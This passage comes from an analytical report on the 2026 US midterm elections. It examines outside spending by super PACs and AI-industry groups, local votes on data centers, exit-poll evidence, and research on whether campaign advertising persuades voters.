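Outside groups on the Republican side spent $833 million in these states, against $464 million on the Democratic side, and lost all four.

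CNN called Ohio for Brown with 88 percent of the estimated vote counted. He then led Jon Husted 48.5 percent to 46.6, according to Stevenson (2026), *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*. SLF had spent $80.9 million against Brown by late October, according to Semblen's *Ohio Senate 2026 ads*, nearly half of what all groups had spent attacking him. But Brown's campaign had raised $68.4 million to Husted's $19.9 million, which offset about half of the Republican advantage in outside money.

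In Texas, Talarico led Ken Paxton by 20 points with 69 percent of the vote counted. The final margin may have been quite different, because counties report at different speeds. Texas PAC supplied 59 percent of the outside money on Paxton's side.

MAGA Inc. and No Going Back concentrated their Senate spending on Michigan, New Hampshire and Texas, and Democrats won all three. The NRSC's spending is harder to trace race by race because the Supreme Court's June ruling let it coordinate unlimited advertising with its candidates, and totals for independent spending exclude coordinated advertising.

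Republicans also had more outside money across the 11 most competitive Senate races. Moore found that groups supporting them had spent over $1 billion by November 1, compared with $687.2 million by groups supporting Democrats and an independent in Nebraska.

### House races where data centers were an issue

HMP earned credit for 91 percent of the $275.8 million it spent in 57 House races. At least three of the Republicans it had attacked over data centers lost. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) lists Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin and Aaron Flint of Montana among the defeated candidates, and Citation Needed lists Mike Lawler of New York.

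These defeats are weak evidence about the effect of the data center ads, because HMP won nearly everywhere, whatever its ads were about. It also chose where to run those ads, presumably picking districts where it expected voters to respond.

HMP had said that "Big Tech investors" spent $600,000 to benefit Flint. It may have meant the $590,000 that PaidForPolitics lists in support of Flint from American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future. That network's main cause is national AI rules.

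The new super PAC Tomorrow Together, which ran ads against the AI industry, attacked four House Republicans in September and later targeted Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas. All six lost. Guardrails Alliance, another group critical of the industry, opposed five candidates in the general election, and they also lost. Gage, who counted the results, warns that most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

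### Local votes on data centers

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, most of them proposals for bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. The industry lost 40, according to Gage, and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published the day after the vote, counted two industry wins.

Data centers lost all 21 of the Ohio measures, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. Most of the results were lopsided. City leaders in Wilmington asked voters to rezone four parcels for data centers, and about 80 percent rejected each request. All 10 communities that voted on outright bans on large data centers approved them, according to The Blade's *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities* (2026). The state already had 125 local moratoriums (Rogelberg,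 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

Measures like these reach the ballot mainly where a project is planned or residents have organized, so the 41 places do not represent the country. But these votes are the only contests that data centers certainly decided, because the ballot question was about nothing else. They also show that people can readily oppose data centers and still vote Republican. Wilmington is the seat of Clinton County, which Trump has carried easily, and many of the people who rejected the rezoning probably vote Republican.

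### Did data centers decide any race for office?

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) took a position between the two, arguing that AI touched on concerns that did move votes, such as the economy and a feeling that the government serves the wealthy.

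Exit polls seem to support a larger role for data centers in the results. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed a data center in their community, and that most of these opponents voted for Democrats.

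Neither finding shows that the issue changed anyone's vote. Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers, so most opponents would probably have voted Democratic even if nobody had mentioned the subject. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a local data center and still voted mainly for Republicans. People also tend to say yes when asked whether something was a factor. When an NBC poll in October asked for the single most important issue facing the country, 3 percent chose AI data centers.

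Christian Britschgi, who wrote the Reason article, thinks the 3 percent understates the issue, because people worry about data centers mainly as a cause of higher electricity prices, and the largest group of voters in the same poll named the cost of living. His point is reasonable for Ohio and the rest of PJM's territory, where data centers have pushed up power costs. But voters had many other reasons to be angry about prices, including the war with Iran, and "cost of living" as a poll answer doesn't show which reasons they had in mind.

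Climate Power, which had urged Democrats to campaign on data centers, also published a survey by Hart Research. It found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). A party can have a large advantage on an issue without gaining many votes from it, especially if the same voters prefer that party on most other issues.

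However, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, according to an analysis by Dave Vorland that Britschgi cites. Britschgi suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the subject no longer set Democrats apart. The pattern could also reflect where campaigns advertise. A Democrat in a close race buys more ads on every subject than one who is far ahead, and will usually win by less.

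Mike Rogers, Paxton and Representative Tom Barrett all lost despite having distanced themselves from the industry. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Texas and Ohio they defeated Greg Abbott and Vivek Ramaswamy, who had both moved toward the critics' position over the summer. Voters may not have believed these late changes of position, but a simpler explanation is that they were voting against Trump's party.

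### Brown's margin in Ohio

Ohio is the best place to look for an effect, because Brown had spent millions of dollars on the issue there and the NRSC had called it Husted's biggest problem. The results do not show an obvious bonus for Brown:

- Brown led by 8 points in the August Fox News poll, 53 to 45 percent, and by 1.9 points when CNN called the race. Husted's share was close to the poll's figure, while Brown's was 4.5 points lower.
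- Compared with Trump's margin in 2024, Ohio moved about 13 points toward the Democrats. Kansas must have moved at least 16 points and South Carolina at least 18 for Democrats to win Senate races there.
- Brown had lost to Bernie Moreno by 3.6 points in 2024, so Brown's own margin improved by only about 5.5 points in a far better year for Democrats.

Other factors complicate all of these comparisons. The polls may have overestimated Brown from the start, as Ohio polls have done with Democrats before. Brown was also well known and had run far ahead of Kamala Harris in 2024, so there were fewer voters left to win over. Data centers were also an issue outside Ohio. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, a Republican she called "Data Center Darline."

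Local observers gave other reasons for Brown's win. *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) credited the emphasis on affordability, which could include electricity bills. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that "the biggest factor" was the collapse in Trump's popularity. Late advertising also covered other subjects. WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC, attacked Husted over a secret payment and the utility FirstEnergy, while SLF attacked Brown over transgender medical care for children.

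Still, the race was close enough that data centers could have decided it. If about one voter in 105 had switched from Brown to Husted, Brown's lead at the time of CNN's call would have disappeared. Opinion on data centers was so one-sided that the issue could plausibly have moved that many people. The polls and results can't confirm that it did, because Trump's unpopularity could also have affected them.

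Data centers did not decide control of Congress. Democrats would still have had 54 senators without Ohio. They had 38 more House seats than the 218 needed for a majority, and HMP's data center ads ran in at least nine districts.

### Does outside money move votes?

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who ran the experiment on donors and access discussed earlier, also studied whether campaigns persuade voters. Their paper *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combines 49 field experiments, nine of them new. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone or at the door, and researchers compare how they and a similar group that wasn't contacted say they will vote. On average, contact had about zero effect on which candidate voters chose in a general election. The paper's best guess was that personal contact in the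 last two months before an election persuaded about one voter in 800.

An effect of that size would have changed Brown's margin by a quarter of a point. But the paper found exceptions, including one that resembles the Ohio race. Contact changed votes when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find voters who could be persuaded by hearing about it. In Oregon in 2008, for example, an abortion-rights group identified voters who shared its views and told them that their Republican senator did not. Brown's ads likewise told Ohioans about an unpopular part of Husted's record that many did not know about. But Brown used television, where a campaign cannot target individual voters nearly as well, and Husted had changed position by the time most people voted.

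Few of the 49 experiments tested television ads, on which super PACs spend much of their money. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied them in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), using races from 2000 to 2018. Campaigns advertise most where they expect a close result, so simply comparing ads with votes would mislead. The researchers instead measured how a county's vote changed when one side's advertising advantage changed. They also compared neighboring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different numbers of ads.

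They found that television advertising won votes, mainly by persuading people rather than by getting a party's own supporters to turn out. The effect was much larger in races for offices such as senator and governor than in presidential elections, where voters already know the candidates well. The effect depends on how much more one side advertises than the other, so when both sides spend enormous sums, their ads can largely cancel each other out.

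SLF's money may therefore have helped Husted in Ohio even though he lost. The Republican side had $100 million more in outside money, and Brown's lead shrank from 8 points in August to about 2. Some of that narrowing may have come from Republican voters returning to their party, as they often do late in a campaign. A benefit is much harder to see in Texas, where Paxton had almost three times as much outside support as his opponent but trailed by 20 points in the early count. He might have lost by more without Musk's $158 million.

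### Why a spender's record proves little

PaidForPolitics also gives success rates for groups that focus on AI. In decided general-election races, supporters of lighter regulation spent 69 percent of their money backing the winning side, and supporters of stronger regulation spent 77 percent. Both rates were far higher than SLF's 3 percent.

The percentages cover only a small part of what the groups spent. The advocates of lighter regulation, mainly the Leading the Future network, had put $36.0 million into the elections by November 11, but the 69 percent covers $6.8 million of that. Most of the rest went to primaries, such as the one Alex Bores lost in Manhattan. The 77 percent covers $1.1 million of the $26.8 million spent by the other side.

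A group can also raise its success rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage counts: Graham's in South Carolina, Flint's in Montana and Laurie Buckhout's in North Carolina. Its wins came mostly in safe seats. SLF could not improve its record this way because its purpose is to win close Senate races, and Democrats won nearly all of those in 2026.

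The Public First network, which favors stronger AI rules and was funded partly by Anthropic, supported candidates of both parties who agreed with it, so its record is a rough test of whether its support decided races. Four Democrats it backed won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener. Among its Republicans, four lost and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If the network's money or message had been decisive, its candidates should have done well in both parties, but their results followed the national swing.

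Across all House and Senate races, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate contests, or 69 percent, but only 44 percent of the $3.2 billion that groups spent on decided general-election races backed a winner. The percentages differ because groups spent modest sums on strong favorites in many races and hundreds of millions of dollars on losing Republicans in a few Senate races. Neither percentage shows what would have happened without the money.

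### Gifts made after October 14

Super PACs did not have to report gifts from the last three weeks of the campaign until December 3, and the main counts of technology money end earlier. Even the donor totals in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* use FEC data from November 9. These counts therefore do not show whether Amazon, Meta or another data center company gave money to SLF or MAGA Inc. in those weeks.

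According to spending reports, Texas PAC spent about $24 million more than the $158 million that matched Musk's gifts. The extra money must have come from another source, not necessarily a technology donor, or from a further SLF transfer.

The November 9 data show how much the Republican side relied on a few people. The 25 largest individual donors to outside groups gave at least $1.03 billion, of which $849 million went to groups working for Republicans and $173 million to groups working for Democrats. Musk's gifts since July equal about a third of the $849 million.

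### What donors and the new Congress plan to do

Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. Gage reported that the group told Politico it was committed for several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares." Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might." Guardrails Alliance said its goal was to make the AI industry's money "politically toxic." Musk, whom Hashim called one of the night's biggest losers, said data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now."

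Technology stocks fell after the election because investors feared that data center construction would slow, Irwin and colleagues reported. Goldman Sachs warned clients to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US data center capacity, according to Hashim. Hashim expects the new Democratic governors of Texas and Georgia to hold back construction.

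WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda in Congress when the new members take office in January 2027. It predicts hearings, subpoenas and demands for documents about how federal agencies have handled chip exports, military uses of AI and cybersecurity. Democrats may also examine companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom. The firm advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that any they make are consistent with what they tell Congress and regulators. That advice would apply to the companies that signed Trump's ratepayer pledge, because a committee could ask what they have paid. WilmerHale earns fees defending companies in investigations, so it has a reason to emphasize the danger, but a House majority can issue subpoenas without the president's consent.

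Passing laws will be harder. Hashim expects an AI safety law in the first months of 2027 that goes further than the draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks lawmakers may also consider data center moratoriums. With 55 senators, Democrats would need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. They would also need Trump's signature, since their 256 House members and 55 senators are far short of the 290 and 67 needed to override a veto.

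Congresswoman Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed limits on AI and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split over the details, because the Democrats who won are a varied group and agree on little about AI.

The industry will also have ties to the new majority through the executives and investors who helped elect it by giving HMP more than $10 million. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, received $104,300 from AI companies and executives, according to Citation Needed. Lawler, one of HMP's targets, received $68,531.
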